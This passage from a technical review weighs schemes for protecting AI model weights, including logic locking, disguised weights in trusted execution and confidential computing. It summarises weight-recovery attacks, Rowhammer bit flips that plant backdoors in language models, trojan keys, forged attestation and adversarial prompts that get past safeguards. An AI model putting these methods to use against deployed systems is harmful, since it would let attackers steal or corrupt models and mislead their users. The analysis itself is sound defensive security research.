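Adding a completely random matrix to W would hide it well, but the TEE would then have to subtract the random matrix's effect, which takes as much work as computing X W itself. Designers therefore have to use disguises that take less computation to undo. Zhou and colleagues found four such disguises in the schemes they studied.

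| Disguise | What it does to W | What the TEE does afterwards | What stays visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation, Π | Reorders the columns | Puts the results back in order | Every column's direction |
| Scaling, D | Multiplies each column by a secret number | Divides by the same numbers | Every column's direction |
| Sparse mask, S | Changes a few entries | Subtracts their effect | Nearly all the entries |
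| Low-rank mask, L | Adds combinations of a few secret vectors | Subtracts their effect | Everything outside those few directions |

Zhou and colleagues proved that any efficient combination of these disguises can be written as

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π.

An attack on this general form therefore covers all the combinations.

### Matching columns with a public model

Wang and colleagues call their attack ArrowMatch because it treats each column of weights as an arrow. They assume the owner fine-tuned a public model, which barely changes the arrows' directions. They measured the change with the cosine distance, which is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006 from its original, while the next closest column was 0.80 away.

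Suppose two columns of a public model are (4, 3) and (0, 5), and fine-tuning changes them to (4.1, 2.9) and (0.2, 4.9). The owner multiplies the first by 0.5 and the second by 3, then swaps them, so the graphics chip receives (0.6, 14.7) and (2.05, 1.45). The cosine distance of (0.6, 14.7) is 0.001 from (0, 5) and 0.37 from (4, 3). The attacker can therefore match it to the second public column, shorten it to that column's length, and correct the remaining error with a little fine-tuning.

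Wang and colleagues tried this on five schemes, using models with up to 1.5 billion weights and less than 1% of the training data. They returned more than 99% of the columns to their original positions. On average, their copies were 1.67 times as accurate as those of an attacker who ignored the disguised weights. Having the undisguised weights would have raised this only to 1.70. In one of the schemes, TSQP, the model had been trained to differ from the public version, but it couldn't differ much without losing accuracy.

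ArrowCloak, which Wang and colleagues designed to stop this attack, ran 2.83 times as fast as a model kept entirely in the TEE. *LoRO*, by Xiong, Sun and colleagues, uses low-rank masks and saves memory by reusing the same few secret factors in every layer. They reported that inference took 1.49 times as long as normal, compared with 112 times for a model run entirely in the TEE. In their tests, an attacker facing the scheme did about as well as one without the weights.

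### Collapse

Zhou and colleagues broke both schemes with an attack called Collapse. It exploits the column directions, which all four disguises leave largely visible.

Many schemes change their keys regularly as a precaution, which lets the attacker collect several disguised versions of the same matrix. The first stage of the attack identifies which columns in two versions come from the same original column. Suppose each version's mask uses two secret vectors, and the attacker takes 32 columns from each version. If both sets come from the same 32 originals, the 64 columns span only 32 + 2 + 2 = 36 dimensions. Each mismatched column adds one dimension. The attacker swaps columns until the total falls to 36, then removes one column from each set at a time to find the individual pairs.

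In the second stage, the attacker compares four aligned versions to identify and subtract the low-rank masks. In the third, the attacker matches the columns to the public model by direction, as in ArrowMatch. Entries with unusually large differences from the public ones probably belong to the sparse mask, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Fine-tuning on at most 1% of the training data corrects the remaining errors.

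The table shows some results against the general form, which combines all four disguises. MNLI tests whether one sentence follows from another, and CIFAR-100 is a set of photographs in 100 categories.

| Model and task | Fine-tuning the disguised weights | Ignoring them | Collapse | Undisguised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | 0.9% | 68.4% | 90.6% | 90.4% |
| BERT-Base, MNLI | 32.0% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
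| Qwen2.5-0.5B, MNLI | 31.8% | 66.4% | 83.4% | 84.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MNLI | 33.3% | 72.4% | 89.3% | 91.4% |

These results come from single runs on fairly small models, and all the tasks are classification, which is easier to restore than the ability to write long texts. But in three further runs on BERT-Base, the attack recovered the exact order of all the columns, so its success doesn't depend only on the final fine-tuning.

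### Stronger disguises

Zhou and colleagues then proposed two disguises that blend columns. In the first, each published column is the sum of two original columns, each multiplied by a secret number, so no published column keeps an original direction. The second also blends the rows and changes the inputs to match. Processing one BERT block took 903 milliseconds, slightly less than with ArrowCloak.

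Against this scheme, Collapse did no better on average than ignoring the weights, but individual results ranged from 0.78 to 1.31 times that level. In the attacker's best case, Qwen2.5-0.5B reached 66.9% on a sentiment test, compared with 51.2% when the weights were ignored, so the disguised weights may still have helped. Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the scheme is universally secure.

*SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, ICML 2026) also blends weight vectors, using random permutations and blocks of Householder matrices, which are orthogonal matrices that reflect vectors. The disguised values can pass through several layers before returning to the TEE, which makes the scheme up to 13.8 times as fast as earlier ones. The paper reports robust security, but Zhou and colleagues did not include SLIM in their tests.

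Another approach leaves the public weights undisguised and puts only the private changes in the TEE, as small add-on matrices called adapters. *AegisGuard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a common defence hampered by slow communication between the TEE and the rest of the machine.

### An attack that needs no public model

Saini and colleagues' simulated attack on TransLinkGuard works even on a model trained from scratch, because it doesn't compare weights with a public model. The version they attacked built all its noise from ten fixed vectors. The noise therefore stayed within the same ten dimensions of a 14,336-dimensional space no matter how the TEE combined the vectors, and the attackers could learn those dimensions and filter the noise out.

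The attack always worked with enough noise samples and never with fewer. Using more fixed vectors only lengthened the attack, in proportion to their number. Restoring a single layer of a model with 405 billion weights took about 101 minutes. At about six minutes a layer, restoring all 32 layers of Llama 3 8B would take a little over three hours. The stolen copy matched the original's score on a mathematics test and generated 240 tokens per second instead of 18, because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

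### What this means for LLA

How these attacks would affect LLA has to be inferred. If the protected model is a fine-tuned version of a public one, the simplest attack would be to replace the locked FFN with the same FFN from the public model, which does not require the key. Only that early FFN would lose the owner's fine-tuning, and a little more fine-tuning might repair most of the difference. The TEE schemes are less exposed to this attack because they disguise weights throughout the model, where the owner's changes are.

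An attacker who wanted the exact weights could apply the same rotation to the public model and match its rows with the locked ones. The rotation would not hide the similarity, because an orthogonal matrix leaves the total size of the difference between two matrices unchanged. Keeping the rotation's random signs secret would not help much. A wrong sign only negates a row, so the attacker could compare each locked row with each public row and its negative, for 32 candidates instead of 16.

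The outliers might make matching slightly harder. If one protected row is much longer than the others, the rotation puts a share of it into every row, making the rows more alike. With 2,048 protected neurons, a row 45 times as long as the rest would make up about half of each rotated row's squared length. Two rotated rows would then have a cosine distance of about 0.5, or 1.5 if the shared part had opposite signs in the two rows. If fine-tuning changed the rows as little as in Wang and colleagues' tests, the right match would still be far closer than any other.

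LLA's fixed key makes little difference here. Collapse needs several disguised versions to remove the low-rank masks, but LLA has no masks, so one locked file is enough. Changing the key regularly would not protect a fine-tuned model, because the attacker could match each new order with the same public rows. If someone unlocked an older version of the owner's model, it could also serve as the public model for an attack on the next one, even if the next one had a new key.

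Wang and colleagues accept that simple disguises may be enough to protect a model trained from scratch against direction matching. If the model were locked with LLA, its owner would still have to worry about an attacker who trains a new down-projection.

Blending the rows with a secret matrix, as SLIM does, would make matching harder. But LLA's switches can only move values, so the chip would also have to do secret arithmetic. Blending still wouldn't stop an attacker from replacing the FFN.

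## Does the lock also prevent tampering and leaks?

Li and colleagues say that LLA defends against model corruption and information leakage as well as theft. A lock provides some secrecy, which helps against theft and leakage, where somebody uses or learns something they shouldn't. But it doesn't protect the model's integrity, because it can't check that the weights are the ones the owner published. Somebody could therefore change the model without its users noticing.

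### What a thief cannot do without the key

Li and colleagues point out that attackers who have a model's weights can copy the model, and can also plant a backdoor in it or craft *adversarial prompts*, which make it produce harmful or misleading content.

An attacker can craft an adversarial prompt by running the model, calculating how replacing each token would change the chance of the harmful answer, making the best replacement, and repeating. Without the key, the attacker can only do these calculations on the scrambled model, so the prompt will probably fail on the real one. An attacker also needs a working copy to train a backdoor into the model, or to generate large amounts of text and search it for passages the model memorised in training.

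This protection ends once an attacker restores the model, even roughly. Adversarial prompts that work on one model often work on similar ones, a kind of transfer studied in a paper by Zou and colleagues that Li and colleagues cite. If the owner fine-tuned a public model, an attacker could craft prompts on the public version without bypassing the lock.

This is even easier for a licensed customer. The weights after the locked block are all public, so a customer who can read the vectors leaving that block can calculate exactly how changing those vectors would affect the answer. The customer could then estimate the locked block's effect by varying its input slightly and observing its output.

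### Attacks that need only queries

Many attacks don't require access to the model's weights. Anyone who can query the model can try different prompts and keep the ones that get past its safeguards. If the model has memorised a medical record or a page of a book, the right prompt may make the model repeat it. A lock can't prevent either attack, because it is designed to leave a licensed copy's answers unchanged. The owner would have to remove sensitive data before training, filter the answers or limit the number of queries.

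LLA also leaves the customer's prompts and the model's replies unencrypted, so a cloud operator who can read the machine's memory can read them. Li and colleagues did not test LLA against data extraction, adversarial prompts or backdoors.

### Why a lock does not detect changed weights

LLA puts only a small fraction of the weights out of order. Anyone who handles the file on its way to the customer can read and change the rest.

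An attacker can make some changes without running the model. After the last block, a language model computes the logits by multiplying each token's vector by an output matrix with one row per possible next token. Suppose the logits are 5 for "yes" and 2 for "no". If an attacker swaps the rows for those two tokens in the file, the logits become 2 for "yes" and 5 for "no", and a licensed chip will give the wrong answer. The key still works, because it only restores the order of neuron values in one early FFN.

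Customers would soon notice such a crude change. A backdoor that responds only to a rare trigger would be harder to spot, but the attacker would need a working model to develop it on. The attacker could use a similar public model and copy the changes into the locked file, or use their own licensed chip.

LLA's ban on unauthorised models rules out the second option. A chip that enforced the ban would also reject an altered file on the customer's machine. But this protection would come from the chip's check, which would work just as well for a model without the lock.

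The usual check for tampering is a digital signature on the file. If the model runs on someone else's machine, the customer also needs *attestation*, a signed report from the hardware about what it is running. Neither helps against changes made to the model in memory after the check.

### What a flipped bit can do

*Rowhammer* is a way to change memory without writing to it. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge, and repeatedly reading one row of cells can drain the charge in neighbouring rows until some bits flip. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, did this for the first time on a separate graphics card, an Nvidia RTX A6000, which is the same type Li and colleagues used to test LLA. The attacker only needs to run a program on the card that holds the victim's model. A single flipped bit lowered the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56 to 80%.

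One flipped bit can do so much damage because computers store fractions with an exponent. *SBFA* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2025) gives the example of a 16-bit weight of 0.5, whose exponent bits are 01110. Flipping the first of these gives 11110, which changes the weight to 32,768.

Such an extreme weight is easy to detect, so Guo and colleagues looked for flips that keep the weight within the normal range for its layer. They scored each weight as

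score = |gradient| × largest change that one flip can make within the range,

where the gradient measures how strongly the model's error depends on that weight. They then tried the 100 best candidates. One flip cut Qwen2.5 7B's MMLU score from 71% to 0%, presumably because the model no longer gave valid answers. In Llama 3.1 8B, they found 52 bits that could each push the score below guessing.

Bit flips can also work like a backdoor. *TFL* (Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan, 2026) uses fewer than 50 flips to make language models give chosen false answers to chosen questions, and it affects other questions much less than earlier attacks did. In one example, the model names William Henry Harrison as the first US president but still answers unrelated questions correctly.

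Both methods need the model's gradients, so a lock would hinder an attacker who has no working copy. Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Invisible Hands*, tried to avoid this requirement by searching a public model with the same architecture as the victim's. They look for the layer that most changes the spread of the activations, then rank its weights by

|weight| × overall size of the activations it multiplies.

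This closely resembles the score LLA uses to choose which neurons to protect, because both methods look for the source of outliers. In a 4-bit version of Llama 2 7B, one flip lowered the MMLU score from 39.5% to 23.5%, about the level of guessing.

Almalky and colleagues expect the same locations to be vulnerable after fine-tuning, but their experiments vary the task and not the victim's weights, so they don't establish this. LLA's rotation would spread each large weight in the protected rows over many rows, so an attacker would have to look for vulnerable weights elsewhere. The results for Llama 3.1 8B suggest that a model can have dozens of vulnerable weights.

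Nvidia advised turning on error correction, which repairs one flipped bit and detects two. That stopped the early attacks on graphics cards, but The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes a 2026 attack, GPUThor, that flips too many bits for error correction to handle. According to TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected*, GPUThor affects four of Nvidia's workstation cards. The attacker must still be able to run programs on the card, as the research-computing consortium OSG (2026) notes in its summary of Nvidia's guidance.

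### Tampering that leaves the weights intact

Even constant checks on the weights would miss some attacks. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) examines bit flips in the cache where a server keeps intermediate results for earlier tokens. Requests that begin with the same text may share these results, so one flip can affect more than one customer.

Attackers can also change the code that runs the model. In *JITterFlip*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) flipped one bit in the software that tells the graphics chip which calculations to do. This software runs on the computer's main processor, so the attack never touched the graphics chip's memory and required no knowledge of the model. Depending on the bit, the four language models they tested either produced gibberish or ran 97 to 125 times more slowly. The slowed models still gave exactly the right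 answers, so checking the answers would not reveal the attack.

In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) changed code on the graphics card itself. They flipped bits in the tables that determine which parts of the card's memory each program may use, so that an ordinary program could read and write all of the card's memory. They then disabled one branch instruction in Nvidia's matrix-multiplication library. This cut the accuracy of five image classifiers from 57–80% to about 0.1%, while their running time changed by less than 7%. Users normally can't inspect code on the card, so this change is harder to detect than altered weights.

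An attacker can also use the same access to steal data. Lin and colleagues' attack, which required error correction to be off, copied a language model's weights. It also captured secret cryptographic keys in 44 of 1,000 attempts, even though each key stayed in memory for only about 0.6 milliseconds. Stolen weights would matter little with LLA, which publishes them anyway, but an attacker with this access could work out LLA's key if the chip wrote its shuffled neuron values to memory.

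### A wrong key as a backdoor

A lock can also give an attacker a new way to tamper. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Exploiting Logic Locking for a Neural Trojan Attack on Machine Learning Accelerators*, which studied accelerators whose designers had locked the circuit to protect its design. They looked for a *trojan key*, a wrong key that makes the chip misclassify one kind of input but hardly affects the rest.

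The assumed attacker is a dishonest foundry that has the locked design and buys a working chip whose test circuitry lets it see how the locked parts should behave. The foundry makes extra chips, loads the trojan key and sells them on the grey market to buyers who run their own models on them. A chip with a good trojan key appears to work, so the foundry can sell surplus chips that logic locking is supposed to make unsellable.

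Locks that resist the SAT attack are especially suitable for this, because their resistance comes from each wrong key corrupting only a tiny share of inputs. In SARLock and a similar scheme, Anti-SAT, the share is 1 in 2ⁿ for a key of n bits. The choice of key determines which inputs are corrupted.

Suppose a locked neuron has a value of about 6.5 for pictures of cars and less than 3 for everything else. A key that corrupts only values between 6 and 7 would affect cars and leave other pictures alone. Xu and colleagues describe such a neuron's output as

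x = g(f(s); k),

where s is the neuron's weighted sum, f is the activation function and k is the key. The locking function g changes nothing if the key is right. To find a trojan key, the attacker gives the target class wrong labels and trains k to match them, while keeping all the model's weights fixed.

Xu and colleagues simulated this on three image classifiers, locking one hardware neuron in each. For each classifier, they looked for one key that targeted class 1 and another that targeted class 6. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

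| Network | Target class | Target class accuracy | Other classes, average | Worst-affected other class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | 1 | −37.4 | −3.1 | −22.0 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 6 | −41.9 | +0.1 | −7.4 |
| ResNet18 | 1 | −50.6 | −2.4 | −7.5 |
| ResNet18 | 6 | −65.0 | −1.5 | −4.9 |
| ResNeXt29 | 1 | −69.5 | −1.7 | −5.0 |
| ResNeXt29 | 6 | −78.6 | −1.7 | −5.9 |

For ResNeXt29, the largest network, accuracy on the target class fell by 74 points on average, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 1.7. The result stayed the same when the locked hardware neuron handled three or five of the model's neurons instead of one. In the much smaller perceptron, the hardware neuron caused more errors on other inputs when it handled two neurons.

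Xu and colleagues had less success in controlling which wrong answer the model gave. When they tried to steer ResNet18 towards a particular class, the probability of that class rose by only 1.15 percentage points on average. The key determines when an error occurs, but not how large it is. This limited control weakens their opening example, in which a face-recognition system mistakes an intruder for a specific authorised person. The attack could more easily stop a system from recognising someone.

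These were small classifiers, and Xu and colleagues did not build a chip. They also expect a single neuron to matter less in a deeper network, although one hardware neuron would then handle many of the model's neurons.

### Would a trojan key work on LLA?

With LLA, the attacker would be whoever puts the key into the chip, or a foundry that can alter the key there. Li and colleagues don't consider such an attacker.

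The attack is harder against LLA because a wrong key usually ruins the model, so a customer would immediately notice a chip with a random wrong key. HPNN looks more vulnerable. Random wrong keys barely affected the larger classifiers, so an attacker could search among many keys for one that harms only one class.

But a trojan key isn't random, and Li and colleagues measured the damage only from random ones. An attacker who knew the right key could start from it and make small changes. Suppose they swap two of the blended neuron values, vᵢ and vⱼ, which belong with rows rᵢ and rⱼ of the down-projection. The FFN's output then changes by

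(vᵢ − vⱼ)(rⱼ − rᵢ).

If an outlier gives both positions the same value, swapping them doesn't change the outlier's effect. The model might then work normally on most prompts and fail on prompts where other neurons make the two values differ.

The rotation makes it difficult to choose those prompts precisely. Any two columns of a Hadamard matrix differ in half their entries, so vᵢ − vⱼ depends on half of the protected neurons. Unlike Xu and colleagues' key, one swap therefore can't respond to just a single neuron. A combination of swaps might be more selective, and an attacker could look for one by training the permutation on deliberately wrong answers, but nobody appears to have tried this.

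Signing the weights would not expose a trojan key, because the weights file would be genuine. The owner could publish test prompts with the logits that a properly licensed chip should produce. These tests would catch a random wrong key, but they might miss a trojan key if none of the prompts contained its trigger.

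## How does locking compare with encryption and trusted execution?

An owner who wants to run a secret model on someone else's machine can also encrypt it, or use hardware that isolates it from the machine's operator. Li and colleagues reject these methods because they add too much overhead, citing papers from 2020 and 2021. Newer graphics chips have cut the slowdown from isolation to a few percent, but researchers have found cheap ways to defeat the isolation with physical access to the machine.

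### Encrypting the file

The owner can encrypt the weights with a standard cipher and give the decryption key only to paying customers. Someone who copies the encrypted file from a disk or a network learns nothing. But the customer's software has to decrypt the weights before an ordinary chip can use them, and whoever controls the machine, including a dishonest customer, can then copy them from memory, as with Clifford and colleagues' hard locks.

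### Encrypting the accelerator's memory

Hua, Umar and colleagues (2020) designed GuardNN, an accelerator that decrypts the weights only inside the chip. The manufacturer gives each chip a private key and a certificate. The model's owner checks the certificate, sets up a temporary key with the chip, and sends the weights encrypted with that key. The chip encrypts everything it writes to external memory, including intermediate results. The owner must trust the chip and its manufacturer, but not the computer that controls the chip.

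To encrypt a block of memory, the chip XORs it with a mask computed from a secret key, the block's address and a version number. The version number must change whenever the block does, because an attacker could XOR two ciphertexts made with the same mask to cancel the mask and see where the values differ. Processors usually store a version number for every block, and fetching these numbers slows them down. A neural network writes to memory in a regular pattern, so GuardNN can derive the numbers from a few counters on the chip.

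Hua and colleagues built a prototype on a reprogrammable chip. Encryption slowed four image classifiers by at most 3.1%, and the researchers say a fourth encryption engine would reduce this to 1.9%. The prototype hid data but did not detect tampering, and it processed at most 350 images a second. A data-centre graphics chip reads several terabytes of memory per second, so the 3.1% figure may not apply to it. The design also does not address attacks that measure power or radiation.

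GuardNN assumes that one party owns both the model and the input, so the chip can encrypt every result for that party and let an untrusted computer choose the operations. When a model is licensed, however, the customer has to be able to read the answers. If the customer could also choose the operations, they could send a vector with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere through one layer and read a row of its weights. The chip would therefore have to accept only operations that the owner had approved. LLA also needs this restriction but doesn't provide it.

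### Confidential computing on graphics chips

*Confidential computing* means running a whole program inside a trusted execution environment. Nvidia's data-centre graphics chips have supported this since the H100, so the owner doesn't have to split the model or disguise its weights. An Intel or AMD processor encrypts the memory of the virtual machine that runs the model, and the processor and graphics chip encrypt the data they exchange. Before sending the model's key, the owner checks attestation reports from both chips.

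Trusted execution separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it, as Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains. The model's owner no longer has to trust the cloud provider, but does have to trust Nvidia and the maker of the processor. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) lists the dependence on a trusted processor as a structural limitation of the H100's protection.

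Jain and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that put the slowdown at about 10 to 20%. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) got much lower figures with newer chips and better software. They ran the same workloads on one machine with the protection on and off.

| Workload on Nvidia B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| One chip, patched software | usually under 1%, at worst 6.5% |
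| Four chips, large mixture-of-experts model | about 1.5% |
| Eight chips, same model | about 3% |
| One chip, standard software, Qwen3 8B | 34–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Much of the avoidable slowdown comes from sending commands from the processor to the graphics chip, each of which takes about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. In one test, the software sent about 185 commands per step of text generation, which added 2.3 milliseconds to a step that otherwise took 4.5. Recording the commands once and replaying them together removes most of this delay.

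With the standard software in the table, the protection instead made the graphics chip wait after each step while the processor collected the new tokens. A patch removed this wait. Software can't remove the delay from encrypting traffic between graphics chips. That delay matters most for long prompts with short replies. With eight chips, the slowdown was about 14% for replies of 256 tokens and about 1% for replies of 2,048.

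Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which may have a commercial interest in low figures, but they describe their settings in detail and report bad results as well as good ones.

### Attacks through the memory socket

Intel and AMD server processors encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, exploited this by placing a small circuit board between a memory module and its socket. They built their equipment with second-hand parts for less than $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

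Suppose an attacker knows that an address holds 0 and sees the ciphertext 9F there. If 9F appears at that address again, the attacker can tell that the value is 0 without breaking the cipher. When an Intel processor signs an attestation report, it fills a table with known values and then looks up entries according to the bits of a secret number that it uses only for that signature. Chuang and colleagues recovered this number by matching the ciphertexts of the lookups to those in the table. Anyone who knows the number can calculate the signing key from the signature, so one signature was enough to obtain the key.

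They could then sign false reports for any computer. They also presented another machine's Nvidia report as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's checks while running programs with no protection. An owner who relied on these checks would send the model's key to the thief.

Intel has indicated that it can't fix the memory encryption in current processors with an update. Intel (2025), in an announcement also titled *TEE.fail*, said it still considers such physical attacks out of scope. AMD (2025), in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, said it plans no mitigations because it also considers them out of scope.

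*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a device that uses $159 worth of parts, takes minutes to install, and blocks chosen writes to memory. The old contents stay in place and still decrypt correctly, so the processor doesn't detect the missing writes. On Intel machines, the researchers used this to gain access to any part of memory. They could then switch a victim's virtual machine into debugging mode and copy its contents unencrypted, or make a backdoored virtual machine pass attestation as a trusted one. The device also interferes with protected virtual machines on AMD processors.

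Some attacks don't need a forged report. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection so that the sender checks a genuine server but encrypts its data for a compromised one. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp, among others.

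Chuang and colleagues report that some services now check that a processor is in a secure data centre, or plan to accept only specific processors known to be in one. Such checks help a model owner who trusts the data centre, but not one who fears that a customer will steal the model from a machine in the customer's own building.

### Are the weights still in plain text?

Asad and Grunseid write that confidential computing keeps the weights encrypted in the graphics chip's memory too, but Jain and colleagues say that only access controls protect this memory, because encrypting it would slow every read. Asad and Grunseid measured only speed and assumed the security, so their results don't establish which account is right. But they found that computation on the graphics chip was almost as fast with protection as without it, which is what one would expect if the memory were unencrypted.

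This memory is in the same package as the processor and has no socket, so an attacker can't simply plug a board into it. But anyone who got around the access controls would find the whole model.

Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM for this situation. The software makes copied memory harder to interpret by loading the model's layers in a random order and scattering their two-megabyte pages around the memory. It can also move the pages again while the model runs, and it slows copying by filling the connection to the processor with dummy traffic. The graphics chip's address tables still lead the authorised program to the right data.

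Jain and colleagues reconstructed up to 11 gigabytes of a model from a memory copy in about eight hours without CloakLM, but could not reconstruct 64 megabytes in that time with it. CloakLM also increased the time needed to copy a 48-gigabyte model from 45 seconds to over eight minutes. It added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte but did not measurably slow the model afterwards.

The attack in this test tried different page orders until the model gave a known correct answer. Sixty-four megabytes is 32 pages, which can be arranged in about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orders. A better attack might not need to guess the whole order at once, because CloakLM leaves the numbers inside each page unchanged. If the owner had fine-tuned a public model, the thief could compare each page with the public weights to find where it belongs.

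CloakLM also assumes that the owner controls the software on the machine. A customer running the model on their own computer could read the address tables and put the pages back in order.

### Computing on encrypted weights

*Homomorphic encryption* lets a machine compute with numbers it can't read. In a simple version, the machine combines a ciphertext of 3 with a ciphertext of 4 and gets a ciphertext of 7. The owner has to trust the cipher but not the chip, its manufacturer or the customer.

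Li and colleagues say that the method requires so much computation that it "can barely be applied in practice". They give no timings, and the two papers they cite date from 2016 and 2018. Another obstacle is that the answers come out encrypted, and the customer can't have the owner's decryption key because it would also decrypt the weights. The owner would have to decrypt every answer and make sure that the customer hadn't sent an encrypted weight instead, so it might as well run the model on its own servers.

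### A hardware fingerprint as a password

Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Authority Backdoor*, which appeared at AAAI 2026, locked image classifiers without changing the chip. Their method adds a small pattern, the *trigger*, to every picture. The trigger is meant to come from a physical unclonable function on the authorised device. The owner trains the model to minimise

L(pictures with the trigger, right labels) + λ L(plain pictures, random wrong labels),

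where L measures the model's error and λ sets how strongly training punishes it for working without the trigger. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet18 got 94.13% of the pictures right with the trigger and 6.02% without it. The second figure is below the 10% expected from guessing because the model had learned to give wrong answers.

Yang and colleagues then broke this version themselves. They kept the stolen model's weights fixed and searched for a replacement trigger, changing each picture x to

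x′ = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ Δ.

Here Δ is the new pattern, and m determines where and how strongly it covers the picture. Training m and Δ on labelled pictures restored accuracy to over 90%.

To prevent this, they retrained the model on very noisy pictures and had it take a majority vote over several noisy copies of each input, so that a small pattern could no longer change the answer. The attack then reached only about 14% accuracy, no better than using plain pictures, but the authorised user's accuracy fell to 78.48%. On a set of road signs, it fell from 98.55% to 62.75%.

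The method guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. The real trigger has to alter the answer, so it must be larger than that, and the guarantee can't rule out that an attacker will find another trigger of similar size. An authorised user could also copy the trigger from the software that adds it to the pictures, whereas LLA's key stays inside the chip.

### Is locking still cheaper?

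The table compares these methods with LLA when the customer has the machine.

| Method | Whom the owner must trust | What an attacker sees | Slowdown | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted file | The customer | The full weights, once loaded | Little after loading | Anyone who can read the memory can copy the model |
| GuardNN | The chip's maker | Encrypted memory and the model's structure | At most 3.1% on a small prototype | A customer who chooses the operations could read the weights |
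| Nvidia confidential computing | Nvidia, and Intel or AMD | Encrypted traffic, and probably plain weights if access controls fail | About 1–3% when well configured | Researchers have forged attestation with cheap hardware |
| Homomorphic encryption | Nobody, if the cipher is sound | Only ciphertext | Very large | The owner must decrypt every answer |
| CloakLM | Whoever controls the software | Scattered pieces of the weights | None measured after loading | The customer can read the address tables |
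| Authority Backdoor | The authorised user | All the weights | A majority vote needs several runs | Hardening costs much of the accuracy |
| LLA | The chip's maker and whoever loads the key | All the weights, some out of order | Under 0.1% more operations, speed not measured | An attacker might replace the locked layer |

The new measurements weaken Li and colleagues' argument about cost. With a 3% slowdown, a customer who needs 100 graphics chips would have to buy about three more. Few owners would choose a less tested method to avoid this expense. Confidential computing also runs on chips that customers can already buy, whereas LLA needs a new chip.

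The argument is stronger for phones, cars and small industrial machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* describes Nvidia's system as a poor fit for places without an H100-class chip. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 papers on models that run on such devices. About half of the defences it covers deal with theft of intellectual property, but only a quarter of the attack papers do, so some of these defences may have had little outside testing. However, LLA works less well on tiny models, which are the easiest to fit on small devices.

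### What a lock could add to encryption

A lock would be more useful as a second barrier. A thief who sent the owner's server a forged attestation report, or copied the weights from a graphics chip's memory, would get a locked model. They would still have to find the key or repair the locked layer. Retraining that layer might cost only a few thousand dollars, so the lock would add little more than some delay and expense.

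Encrypting the weights would block most attacks on LLA, because they start from the published weights. An attacker could no longer search for the key, retrain the locked layer or compare it with a public model. A chip that also encrypted its external memory would hide the shuffled neuron values, which could otherwise reveal the key. But a chip that could do all this securely would already protect the model, so the lock would matter only if the encryption failed.

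If the owner combined the two, it would lose one of LLA's main attractions, the ability to publish the weights openly. It could still use the lock internally by giving its data centres only locked copies, so that an employee who leaked a copy would not leak a working model.

### Who would build the chip?

Li and colleagues don't name any manufacturer that plans to build LLA into a chip. A company that sells general-purpose accelerators has little reason to add a circuit that benefits only certain model owners, especially if it also has to manage their keys. A company like Google, which designs both models and accelerators, would gain more. But it can also keep the chips in its own data centres or install machines that it operates itself, as Amazon does for Anthropic's models.

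Customers may also distrust a chip that can block a model from running. In 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors in its H20 chip, while members of the US Congress proposed requiring exported AI chips to verify their location. Nvidia responded that its chips do not have kill switches and should not have them. LLA would leave the rest of the chip working, but expiring keys would let a model's owner cut off a customer remotely, which could raise similar objections.

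Restrictions built into a chip may not last, either. In the September 2026 talk *FACEB13D exploit*, Krohn (2026) described unlocking the full computing power and 64 gigabytes of memory of Nvidia's CMP 170HX, a restricted card related to the much more capable A100. The exploit did not recover a model key, but it shows that people with physical access to a chip can remove limits set by its manufacturer.
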